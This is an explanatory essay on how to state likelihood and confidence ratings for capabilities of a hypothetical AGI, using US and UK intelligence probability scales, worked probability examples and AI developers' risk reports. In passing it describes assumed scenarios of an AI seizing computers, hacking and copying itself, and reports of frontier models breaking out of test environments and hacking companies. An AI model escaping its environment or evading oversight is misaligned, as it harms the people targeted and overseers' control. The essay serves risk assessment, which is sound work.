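# Likelihood and confidence ratings of a hypothetical AGI's capabilities, and how to structure the threat assessment

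## What is being rated, and how to state it

A capability assessment of a hypothetical AI system is a written judgement about what that system could do. Testers normally measure an AI system's capabilities by giving it tasks and counting the successes. They cannot test a system that nobody has built, and they should not run a test that would itself cause the damage, such as letting a powerful system try to copy itself across other people's computers. In these cases the assessor has to reason from indirect evidence, as an intelligence analyst does about a foreign missile that no outsider has seen fly. Intelligence analysts attach two ratings to such a judgement. Likelihood is the probability that the claim is true, given as a number or as a word with a defined range. Confidence, graded low, moderate or high, is the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement, so a claim can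 be very likely and still carry low confidence.

Governments also want these assessments. In October 2026 President Donald Trump announced a White House task force on AI under the US director of national intelligence (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on the risks, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Its subjects include cybersecurity and standards for advanced models, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that its charter reportedly includes the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report hacking incidents. US intelligence agencies also screen frontier models (the most capable current systems) before release, under a voluntary arrangement described in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). These agencies can test a finished model,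 but a task force advising on the models of the next few years has to assess systems it cannot yet test.

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models must identify, assess and report risks throughout a model's life, starting before it reaches the market, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The drafters assumed these rules would bind only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Each of those companies must assess cyber offence and loss of control, along with two other risks that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

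Some of the people asking for these ratings think there is little time. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, cites experts who say that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis saying in June 2026, "We're only a few years out now", though the article's own view is that the heads of AI companies are too optimistic. A capability rating does not have to settle this dispute, because it estimates what the system could do if it existed.

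### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary, and METR's *AGI*, a short paper from a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists several. A 1997 definition covered systems usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels in 2023, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". Other definitions are based on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. METR uses the term for AI that automates the great majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects.

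These definitions of AGI are not interchangeable in a threat assessment. A system that is usable in any military operation can presumably break into computers, whereas a company could in principle earn $100 billion from a system with no skill at intrusion. Progress in one field also doesn't reliably carry over to others. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, calls AI capabilities "spiky", for instance far above human level in parts of mathematics but weak in aspects of common sense. An assessor can therefore infer rather little about any particular skill from the label "AGI" and has to specify the system separately.

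A capability is what a system succeeds at when it tries, under stated conditions and at a stated success rate. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average score across a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a chosen baseline, even under small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability for each task by the probability that the model solves it within a fixed computing budget. It sets a lower threshold, below which success is practically impossible, and an upper one, above which the model solves the task reliably. Between the two, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. A single failure is also weak evidence, since it may come from random variation in the output, an ambiguous question or a scoring script that misread the answer, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points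 out. On all these accounts, a capability is a pattern across many trials. An unbuilt system has had no trials, so a claim about its capability is a prediction of how they would turn out.

The words "when it tries" raise a problem familiar to philosophers. If "can" means "would succeed if it tried", then a person too afraid of spiders to try picking one up can still do it, because they would succeed if they tried. Many people would say that this person cannot do it. This kind of argument is called the Lehrer-Chisholm objection, and Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, offers an account of why it has such force. The AI counterpart is a model whose developer has trained it to refuse every request to hack. Threat assessors do best to adopt the convention that such a refusal reflects what the model is inclined to do. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability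 latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training to acquire it. Latent capabilities have to count because someone other than the developer may prompt the model.

Propensity is how readily a system does something it can do. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, gives examples from the Code: offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight are capabilities, while misalignment with human intent and "lawlessness" are propensities. Opportunity is the access, resources and surroundings that let a system use its capabilities. According to CSET's summary, the Code uses the related term "affordances". Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on a science and technology blog, illustrates a lack of opportunity with a small datacentre in the middle of the Amazon jungle that houses an AGI but could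 do nothing of interest.

A threat is a prospect of harm, and it depends on capability, propensity, opportunity and the defences in place. Published probabilities often describe threats even when they sound like statements about capabilities. For example, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey of officials on the odds that humans lose control of AI. Any such percentage combines judgements about what future systems will be able to do, what they will be inclined to do and how well people will guard against them, so two officials could both answer 10% and disagree about all three.

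### Assumed and estimated capabilities

An assessor can either stipulate a capability, meaning assume it for the sake of argument, or estimate it from evidence. Both are legitimate, but readers easily confuse them because the finished sentences look the same.

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, is a clear case of estimation, because evidence can change its figures and they can turn out wrong. Steinhardt projected the properties of GPT2030, a large language model of the year 2030. He took the human thinking rate as 380 words per minute and measured GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 370. He expected commercial pressure to increase speeds until further gains brought little practical benefit, and his median forecast was 5 times human speed, with a range from 0.5 to 20 times. To estimate how much work copies of the model could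 do, he reasoned that whoever can afford to train a model already owns enough hardware to run a great many copies of it. His median was enough computing for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million years.

Steinhardt later wrote about a stronger system, GPT2030++, but this time he assumed its capabilities and rated catastrophe scenarios based on them. He assumed that it had superhuman skill at programming, hacking, persuasion and the conceptual side of protein design; that it could copy itself, given the hardware, and pool what its copies learn; and that it thought 5 times as fast as a person and planned at least as well. In the first scenario, a drive to collect information leads the system to seize computers. In the second, competition between firms rewards increasingly ruthless AI systems. In the third, a state's cyberattack spreads beyond its target,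 and in the fourth, terrorists design a virus. For each scenario, he put the probability that something like it would be possible at between 3% and 20%.

Those percentages apply only if the assumed system exists. Steinhardt said that they are not the probability of the event, which also requires that such a system appears, makes the attempt and succeeds. His median date for a system at that level was 2035. If that means a 50% chance by 2035, the chance that the system exists by then and that a given scenario is possible falls to between 1.5% and 10%, without accounting for whether the system would try. More importantly, the exercise is not evidence that future AI will hack at a superhuman level, because Steinhardt assumed that ability from the start.

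*Set Sail For Fail?* makes its assumptions in the opposite direction. It describes a deliberately limited AGI with no advanced nanotechnology, no more power over people than the best human con artist, and no recursive self-improvement (the process in which a system makes itself better at making itself better). This leaves speed, memory and planning. The aim is to find out how much danger remains without the contested abilities, and the essay concludes that plenty does. This is a sound way to argue, since a conclusion that needs fewer assumptions convinces more people. But it doesn't support the view that a real AGI would lack the excluded abilities. The essay also stipulates propensity by giving its AGI the explicit goal of making the Earth uninhabitable, so it offers no information on how likely such a goal is.

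Government planners also work from assumed systems. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players acted as US policymakers during an AI-related crisis. In the scenario, China exploited public anger over job losses and AI safety, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to work out who was behind the attacks in time to respond. The games provide some evidence about how governments might cope, but none about what an AGI could do, because the designers decided the setting in advance.

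A careful assessment therefore lists its assumptions separately from its estimates and puts no capability on both lists. A surprisingly high rating is worth checking against the assumptions, which may already include the capability being rated.

### Why nobody can rate "it can hack"

Suppose one assessor gives the sentence "an AGI can hack" 99% and another gives it 5%. They may not disagree, because they are interpreting the sentence differently. The first takes it to mean that an AGI can break into at least one badly protected computer, which is already true of existing systems. TVW mentions reports of frontier models that broke out of their test environments and hacked into real companies. The second assessor is thinking of an AGI that can enter any network at any time. No evidence could show which rating is right, since the sentence does not specify what would make it true.

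A claim can be rated when two people who knew all the facts would have to agree on whether it was true. For a capability claim, this requires specifying at least eight things. Changing any one of them can move the claim from nearly certain to nearly impossible.

| What the claim must fix | A reading that makes success easy | A reading that makes success hard |
|---|---|---|
| The system | A model with memory, security tools and the means to run code | A model that can only return text |
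| Number of copies | 1,000 in parallel | One |
| Access | The open internet and a valid employee login | A computer with no network connection |
| Budget | $10 million for servers and services | Nothing |
| Time | A year | An hour |
| Target and defences | A neglected home router | A bank whose staff watch the network day and night |
| Human help | An employee who hands over passwords | Nobody |
| Success rate | One attempt in a hundred | Ninety-nine attempts in a hundred |

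The rows for the system and for human help are easy to underrate. A language model on its own only scores possible next pieces of text, and it can act on the world only through the software that people put around it. Better software can improve the results of an unchanged model, so "the system" has to mean the model together with its tools. Human help needs its own row because "the model can write working malware" could be true while "a beginner can write working malware with the model's assistance" is false, or the reverse.

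In his forecast, Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be superhuman at hacking, but gave neither a probability nor a test for this. He also gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari by itself, as defined in a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The Ferrari claim matters much less, but it is the only one of the two that a later reader can mark right or wrong.

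### Two probabilities inside "can"

Success rate needs more care than the other items, because "can" may mean "does so dependably" or "does so at least once". Take a system that succeeds in 30% of its attempts to enter a certain kind of network. Anyone who wanted a dependable tool would say that it cannot do the job, since the chance of eight or more successes in ten attempts is about 0.2%. The owner of the network has to worry about a single success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 3%, and the chance of at least one success is therefore about 97%. In general, for a success rate p and n independent attempts, it is

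1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The effect grows with the number of copies. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent copies have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Attempts by copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, though, because the copies share the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and therefore the same blind spots. Suppose that the system never succeeds against half of the networks, because they require a technique it lacks, and succeeds 60% of the time against the other half. Its overall rate is still 30% per attempt, but ten attempts on one randomly chosen network now give only about a 50% chance of success, because repeated attempts don't help against the resistant half. In the extreme case, where attempts always succeed against 30% of networks and never against the rest, the chance stays at 30% however many attempts are made.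 The same 30% per-attempt rate is thus compatible with a ten-attempt success rate of 97% (if attempts are independent), 50% or 30%. A failed attempt may also change the chance that the next one succeeds, by alerting the defenders or by giving the system information it can use.

All of this concerns how often a system succeeds, given that it has the skill. Whether it has the skill is a separate uncertainty, and usually the larger one for an unbuilt system. Suppose an assessor believes there is a 40% chance that the system will have a skill that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, and a 60% chance that it will have no such skill. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 40% of 97%, or about 39%. Averaging the success rate to 12% before applying the formula gives 72%. This is wrong because it treats uncertainty about whether the system has the skill as chance that varies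 from one attempt to the next. A system without the skill will fail every time, so no number of attempts can raise the total above 40%.

For that reason, a success rate belongs in the assessor's claim about the system. The likelihood is the probability that the claim, including that rate, is true.

### The example system

A single worked case makes the method easier to follow. The example system is a hypothetical AGI with these properties, all of them stipulated:

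- Each copy does computer-based work as well as a skilled professional in the field concerned, and at the same speed, but without breaks.
- It runs as 1,000 copies of one model, which can exchange messages and files. Its operator supplies the hardware for them.
- It has ordinary internet access and the usual tools of the trade, including the means to write and run code.
- It has $100,000 to spend on anything that a member of the public can buy online.
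- It has no inside help. Nobody who works for a target, or for its own operator, gives it passwords, private information or special access.

In 30 days, the 1,000 copies work a total of 720,000 hours, about as much as 360 people working 2,000 hours each in a year. Whether the copies can achieve more than a single professional depends on how well the task divides and how many blind spots they share.

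The specification settles some questions in advance. Testing networks for weaknesses is a computer-based profession, so the example system is assumed to be able to do what one competent tester does, and presenting this later as a finding would be circular. The estimates concern results that the specification leaves open, such as whether the system overcomes a particular standard of defence. The specification also leaves open whether the system can read its own weights. This matters greatly for copying or modifying itself, so any claim about either has to specify whether the system has that access.

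Now take the vague claim "the system could hack into a company". A ratable version runs as follows:

> If the example system tries, it gains administrator control of a company's central login system within 30 days in at least 50% of campaigns. Each campaign targets a different company, using all 1,000 copies and the full budget. It starts from the public internet with no login. The companies have 500 to 2,000 employees, install critical security updates within 14 days, require a second proof of identity at every login, and pay a security team to watch the network around the clock.

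The opening words exclude propensity. One campaign counts as one attempt, however many times the individual copies try, which solves the repeated-attempts problem within a campaign. The 50% is the success rate and is part of the claim. An assessor who writes "likelihood 80%" means that there is an 80% chance that the true success rate is 50% or higher, not that the system would get into 80% of companies.

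Someone could in principle check the claim by building the system and testing it on realistic replicas of such companies' networks. The numbers in the claim are choices, and others would do as well, but they have to stay fixed once the claim is rated. If the time limit changes from 30 days to a year, or the security team is absent at night, the claim is a new one and needs its own rating.

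## Likelihood words and confidence levels

Once a claim is specific enough to rate, the assessor has to choose how to express the rating. Words such as "likely" are quick to write, but readers can take them to mean very different probabilities. American intelligence officials discovered this in 1951, and the scales US and British analysts use today came from attempts to fix the problem.

### From "serious possibility" to official scales

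In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the other members of the board, the lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. They had all approved the same phrase without noticing that they disagreed about how likely an invasion was.

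Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign odds to the words. They began with eleven phrases, but decided that their evidence could not justify such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them anyway. They then started from the numbers instead and used only five grades. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10. "Probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5.

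Kent kept "possible" off this list. He wanted analysts to reserve it for important matters whose odds they could not estimate at all, and never to strengthen it with an adjective such as "serious". In his example, an analyst can judge from the aircraft parked at a newly photographed airfield that it is almost certainly military, but cannot estimate the odds that its owners will lengthen the runway, because they may not have decided. Many questions about unbuilt AI systems are like the one about the runway, because the developers have yet to make the design choices that would settle them. An assessor can use "possible" in Kent's sense to avoid giving odds on such questions, although Kent warned that readers stop noticing the word if they see it too often.

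Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the project gave language a false precision. Kent conceded that many readers were poets too and would not notice the careful definitions. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and spent the next decade persuading people one at a time.

*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a trial of numerical probabilities that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began in January 1976. In selected reports, analysts gave a percentage for the probability of a judgement and a letter, A, B or C, for their confidence in the source material. Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, thought that analysts should be able to use percentages if weather forecasters could. The DIA surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages but few liked the letters, so the agency dropped the letters and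 extended the percentages to all major judgements in one series of reports.

Only 17% of those surveyed replied, and they may have been the ones who cared most. A separate 1977 study, based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, found little concern about the lack of a probability scale. The DIA's practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably faded out around 1979. Marchio thinks the departure of its main supporters was among the most important reasons. An analyst who took part also blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track which judgements came true. That failure seems especially damaging, because being able to check a forecaster's record is one of the best reasons for using percentages.

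Confidence grades came back after US agencies wrongly judged in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2005 an official commission criticised analysts for not stating the basis of their most critical judgements. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, soon began to print definitions of its likelihood terms and of high, moderate and low confidence. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), made a numerical scale binding on all US intelligence agencies. Analysts call it Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, and the FAS archive of such directives still lists the 2015 version.

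### The US and UK scales

British analysts use the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a seven-grade scale that the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also uses it to assess the effect of AI on cyber threats.

| US words (ICD 203) | US range | UK words (PHIA) | UK range |
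|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
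| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The UK scale has six gaps of about five points each, so no term covers roughly 30 percentage points. Most of the gaps do little harm, because the limits are approximate and an analyst who believes 77% can round to a neighbouring grade. But "realistic possibility" ends below 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%, which leaves no term for an even chance. The US scale's neighbouring ranges instead share their end points, so a probability of exactly 80% is both "likely" and "very likely".

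An analyst who thinks something has a 42% chance would have to call it "unlikely" in the United States and a "realistic possibility" in the United Kingdom.

The US and UK scales are both crude at the low end, which may matter most for AI threats. The US scale has no word for anything below 1%. On the UK scale, "remote chance" covers both one in twenty and one in a million, a difference that would matter if the event were a catastrophe. People who write about AI safety have discussed borrowing either the UK scale or the one used by the UN's climate panel. The climate panel's terms make finer distinctions near 0% and 100%, but their ranges overlap. When an assessor needs to discuss a very small chance, it is better to give the number.

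In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst argues for cutting the official scale to four grades, because nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. This somewhat misdescribes the scale, most of whose ranges are 10 to 25 points wide. The analyst's experience is better evidence. Only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote or edited used the ICD 203 framework, and colleagues sometimes argued over whether an event was "likely" or "very likely" when the customer only needed to know that it was likely. A simpler scale might well get more use, but it would also hide more changes, which is a serious drawback for a technology whose abilities grow from month to month.

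### What a confidence level adds

A confidence level rates how well supported a likelihood judgement is. Under the National Intelligence Council's definitions, which Marchio reprints, high confidence generally means the information is good or the question allows a solid answer, though the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not good enough or corroborated enough for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is questionable or fragmentary, or the analysts have serious doubts about their sources.

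Two judgements that both stand at 50% show why a second grade is useful. The first is that a coin will land heads on its next toss. The assessor has examined the coin and watched thousands of tosses, about half of which came up heads. The second is that an unseen AI system will succeed at its next attempt at some task. The assessor believes that the system either has the necessary skill and succeeds 90% of the time, or lacks it and succeeds 10% of the time. The assessor has no idea which is true and gives each an even chance, so the probability of success is half of 90% plus half of 10%, or 50%.

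Suppose the assessor now tries each once. If the coin lands heads, the chance of heads on the next flip is still 50%. If the AI system succeeds, the chance that it has the skill rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance that it will succeed again rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If it fails, the chance of success next time falls to 18%. The assessor should have high confidence in the judgement about the coin, because one trial doesn't change it, and low confidence in the judgement about the system, because one trial changes it a lot. Someone who has to act on the judgement about the system would be wise to test it first.

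The example also suggests a limit on how the two grades can combine. Suppose that an assessor gives a claim a probability p, and that further evidence will eventually prove it true or false. With probability p the figure will rise by 1 − p, and with probability 1 − p it will fall by p. The average size of the change is therefore

2p(1 − p)

If an assessor gives a claim probability p, they can expect new evidence to move that estimate by at most 2p(1 − p) on average. This limit is 50 percentage points when p is 50%, 32 points when p is 80%, and about 6 points when p is 97%. A claim can therefore sensibly be "very likely" with low confidence, particularly towards the lower end of that range, but "almost certain" with low confidence is much harder to defend. An assessor who thinks the evidence is that poor should usually choose a less extreme likelihood.

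Some US analysts doubt that likelihood and confidence are distinct, since weak evidence should affect both. They have a point, but an assessor can take full account of weak evidence when setting a likelihood and still arrive at 50%, as with the unseen system. The reader can't tell from the likelihood alone that one test could overturn it. A more ambitious approach replaces the single probability with two figures, Belief and Plausibility, which separate the evidence for a claim from the evidence against it and allow for ignorance.

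ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". Sentences that mixed them had already puzzled senior officials. If a report says "We have low confidence that the system will probably succeed", one reader will conclude that success is less than probable, and another that it is probable but the evidence is thin. Using two sentences removes the ambiguity: "The system will probably succeed. We have low confidence in this judgement, because nobody has tested a similar system."

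UK analysts base a confidence rating on the information they have, the rigour of their analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. For an unbuilt AI system, information is poor because nobody has observed the system, and volatility is high because the field changes quickly. Careful analysis can only partly make up for these problems, so high confidence will be rare and mostly limited to claims that follow almost directly from the system's specification.

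If nearly every rating in an assessment carries low confidence, the grade doesn't help the reader tell them apart. The UK system partly addresses this by having analysts add a short statement of where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would raise confidence. For a hypothetical AGI, this statement is probably more useful than the grade itself, because a research team can act on an explanation such as "low, since no one has tried this with many copies".

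### How readers understand the words

An official definition helps only if readers know it or would have guessed something close to it. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (Wark, 1964), published in the CIA's in-house journal, reports a survey answered by 240 intelligence analysts and 63 officials on policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Respondents assigned each of 41 expressions a probability in steps of ten points, or marked it as unsuitable for a number. Only 16 expressions reached consensus, which Wark defined as at least 70% of respondents answering within 10 points of the most common answer.

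| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Range in ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 90% | 99% | 95–99% |
| Highly probable | 90% | 83% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20–45% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | None |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | None |

As Kent's experience would suggest, the analysts disagreed about what his phrase "serious possibility" meant. Their answers had two separate peaks, so there were at least two common readings. Many answers for "possibly" were recorded as 50%, partly because Wark recorded the midpoint when someone marked a range. A person who thought that "possibly" covered everything from 10% to 90% was therefore recorded as answering 50%.

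The official range for "unlikely" also fits these answers poorly. Four-fifths of the analysts placed the word between 10% and 30%, whereas ICD 203 extends it to 45%. An analyst who believes that a system has a 40% chance of defeating a certain defence must call that "unlikely", and many readers would probably take the word to mean about 20%. The policy officials consistently chose lower probabilities than the analysts, which makes misunderstanding more likely. For "highly likely", their most common answer was 80% and the analysts' was 90%.

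Wark's results are more than sixty years old, and he acknowledged their weaknesses. He ran the survey informally, colleagues may have compared answers, and people who disliked defining the words with numbers probably didn't return the form. Later work supports his results, though. The former CIA officer Richards Heuer described an experiment in which 23 NATO officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. They largely agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the others.

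Writers often try to prevent misreadings of likelihood words by including a table of definitions. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested this approach in an online experiment with 924 people, using the ICD 203 terms. Some participants saw the numerical range in brackets after each phrase. Others could click to open the full table or hover over the phrase to see its range, and a control group saw only the words. Participants' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time with the range in the text, compared with 32% in the control group. Only the bracketed ranges made a substantial difference. Assessors should therefore put the range beside a likelihood word every time they use it, even if that looks repetitive.

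### Numbers and the charge of false precision

If the number has to be there anyway, the assessor could drop the words. A 2011 report by the US National Research Council, which Marchio quotes, urged intelligence agencies to use numerical probabilities wherever possible. It argued that without them, analysts could neither communicate their conclusions clearly nor measure their accuracy over time. Numerical probabilities can also be combined. An assessor who thinks that a system has a 40% chance of getting into a network, and a 50% chance of remaining unnoticed if it does, can multiply the two to get a 20% chance of both. To do the same with "unlikely" and "roughly even chance", the assessor would first have to convert them back into numbers.

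The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% might look more exact than it is. Several analysts in the DIA's trial had the same worry about attaching percentages to hunches.

This worry is reasonable for figures such as 37.4%, but it is a weaker argument against numbers in general. "Likely" on the UK scale already means about 55–75%, so an analyst who uses the word has given a numerical range that the reader has to look up. If a single figure seems too exact, the assessor can round it or give a range as wide as the evidence requires. A hunch expressed in words is still a hunch, and it is harder to check afterwards whether it was accurate.

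Some readers will trust a percentage more than they should, so the confidence level and the reasons for it need to appear near the number.

### The words that AI developers use

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rates risks in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models autonomously taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic later used almost the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6. Both ratings apply to threats, not to capabilities alone.

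The phrase "very low" has remained in use while the risk it describes has grown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the testing and safety report released with the model in June, rates the alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again rated the risk "very low", largely because Claude Fable 5 had received that rating and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying alignment properties. thezvi's newsletter commentary *Claude Opus 5* quotes a fuller version of the rating, which puts the risk higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

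It is impossible to work out from the words how much higher the risk is. They would fit a rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, or from 1% to 1.1%. In the executive summary of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic gives no percentage for "very low", and the term is not on the US or UK scale. Borrowing a range from elsewhere would be risky. According to Marchio, a 1983 US estimate of the Soviet space programme defined "very low" as less than 10%. Applied to Anthropic's rating, this would allow a 9% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, which can hardly be what the company means by a risk just above negligible. UK Government standards would require analysts to explain any term they use from outside the yardstick.

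On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk rating in the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. Readers could see that the two ratings were one step apart, but not how much the risk differed. If the card had used percentages, such as 3% and 0.3%, they could have seen that the error was tenfold.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This change and the Opus 5 card were three weeks apart. Without numerical ranges for "very low" and "low", an outsider cannot tell whether the estimate rose sharply or was already near the boundary and rose slightly.

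In the same August report, Anthropic kept a rating of "low" for the risk from automated research and development, in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems. But the company said it was less confident in this rating than in previous reports, according to Webull, an investment platform that carried the news. Its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, likewise describes the rating as unchanged but held with less conviction. If Anthropic had published only the rating, without its confidence level, readers would have assumed that nothing had changed.

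The blogger also reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, and that this made the threat from known chemical and biological weapons look different in retrospect. Anyone relying on the earlier rating needed to know that it was based partly on those filters. Neither a likelihood nor a confidence level shows this, so an assessor also has to write down the basis of each rating.

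### The rating entry

A rating entry is one graded judgement in five parts:

- The claim, with all the conditions that make it ratable.
- The likelihood, as a percentage or a range of percentages, with the ICD 203 word beside it.
- The confidence level, in a sentence of its own.
- The basis, which covers the evidence, the assumptions and the main steps of the reasoning.
- What would change the rating, in the form of observations that would raise or lower it.

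ODNI already asks analysts to explain why they are uncertain, to state the assumptions their judgement depends on and, where appropriate, to name indicators that would change that judgement.

The example system's copies can work as many hours in 30 days as about 360 professionals do in a year, but they may not be able to finish such a team's year-long project in that time, because some steps have to wait for others. Each copy works for at most 720 hours in 30 days, which is 36% of the roughly 2,000 hours a person works in a year. If the longest chain of dependent steps takes more than 36% of the human team's year, copies working at human speed cannot finish in time, no matter how many there are.

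| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the example system tries, its 1,000 copies complete within 30 days a software project that took 360 professionals a year, in at least 50% of such projects. They start from the same written requirements, have the full $100,000 budget and ordinary internet access, and get no human help. The product must pass the original customer's acceptance tests. |
| Likelihood | 25% (unlikely). |
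| Confidence level | Low. |
| Basis | The specification gives the copies enough total hours. The assessor sees a 50% chance that the chain of dependent steps is short enough in most such projects. If it is, the assessor sees a 50% chance that the copies coordinate well enough, and avoid enough shared mistakes, to pass the tests at the stated rate. Both figures are judgements without measurements behind them. |
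| What would change it | Up: 100 copies of a weaker model finish a project of known size in a third of the human team's time. Down: records of large projects show dependent chains that usually fill more than half the schedule, or extra copies stop shortening the work after the first few dozen. |

A critic who thinks that 25% is too low can dispute one of the two judgements in the basis. Changing the first from 50% to 80%, for example, would raise the rating to 40%, which is still "unlikely" under ICD 203.

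## Evidence from weaker systems and trends

The 25% rating for the software project rests on two unmeasured judgements. An assessor can use measurements of existing systems to support such judgements better, in three ways. The first is to argue that a stronger system will be able to do whatever a weaker one has done, which sets a lower bound on the stronger system's capabilities. The second is to extend a trend in measured performance. The third is to reason from a proxy task to the real one. A proxy task is a safe, testable task used as evidence about a capability that nobody tests directly.

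### The lower bound

If a current model can do something, a more capable successor can probably do it too. This argument needs no forecast, which makes it the safest of the three, but it has four premises:

- The weaker system did the task at a known success rate, and not in one lucky run.
- The new system is at least as good at every skill the task needs, and not just better overall.
- The new system has at least as much access, time, money and software.
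- The target is no harder than it was.

A model can be better than its predecessor overall but worse at some tasks, so the predecessor's abilities are not always a lower bound for the new model's. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer Zvi judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to be more intelligent but thought it "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". That is one user's impression. Test results also depend on the software around the model. When METR (2026) moved its tests to a new software framework, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly lower.

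The argument can also fail because of cost, since a weaker system may have succeeded by spending more money than the new one has available. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on how the company's researchers use AI agents, daily usage at the 90th percentile came to $23,000 at list prices. At that rate, $100,000 would last less than five days. The example system avoids this problem only because its operator supplies the hardware.

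Refusals don't weaken a lower bound on capability, since the bound assumes the system is trying to do the task. But they matter for claims about what a beginner could do with the model's help. If a newer model refuses beginners' requests more reliably, such a claim may become false even though the model's skill has grown.

The example system's specification can prevent a current model's achievement from serving as a lower bound on what the system can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Each copy of the example system works at human speed, so the system may be unable to repeat something a current model achieved through speed, unless the work can be divided among many copies.

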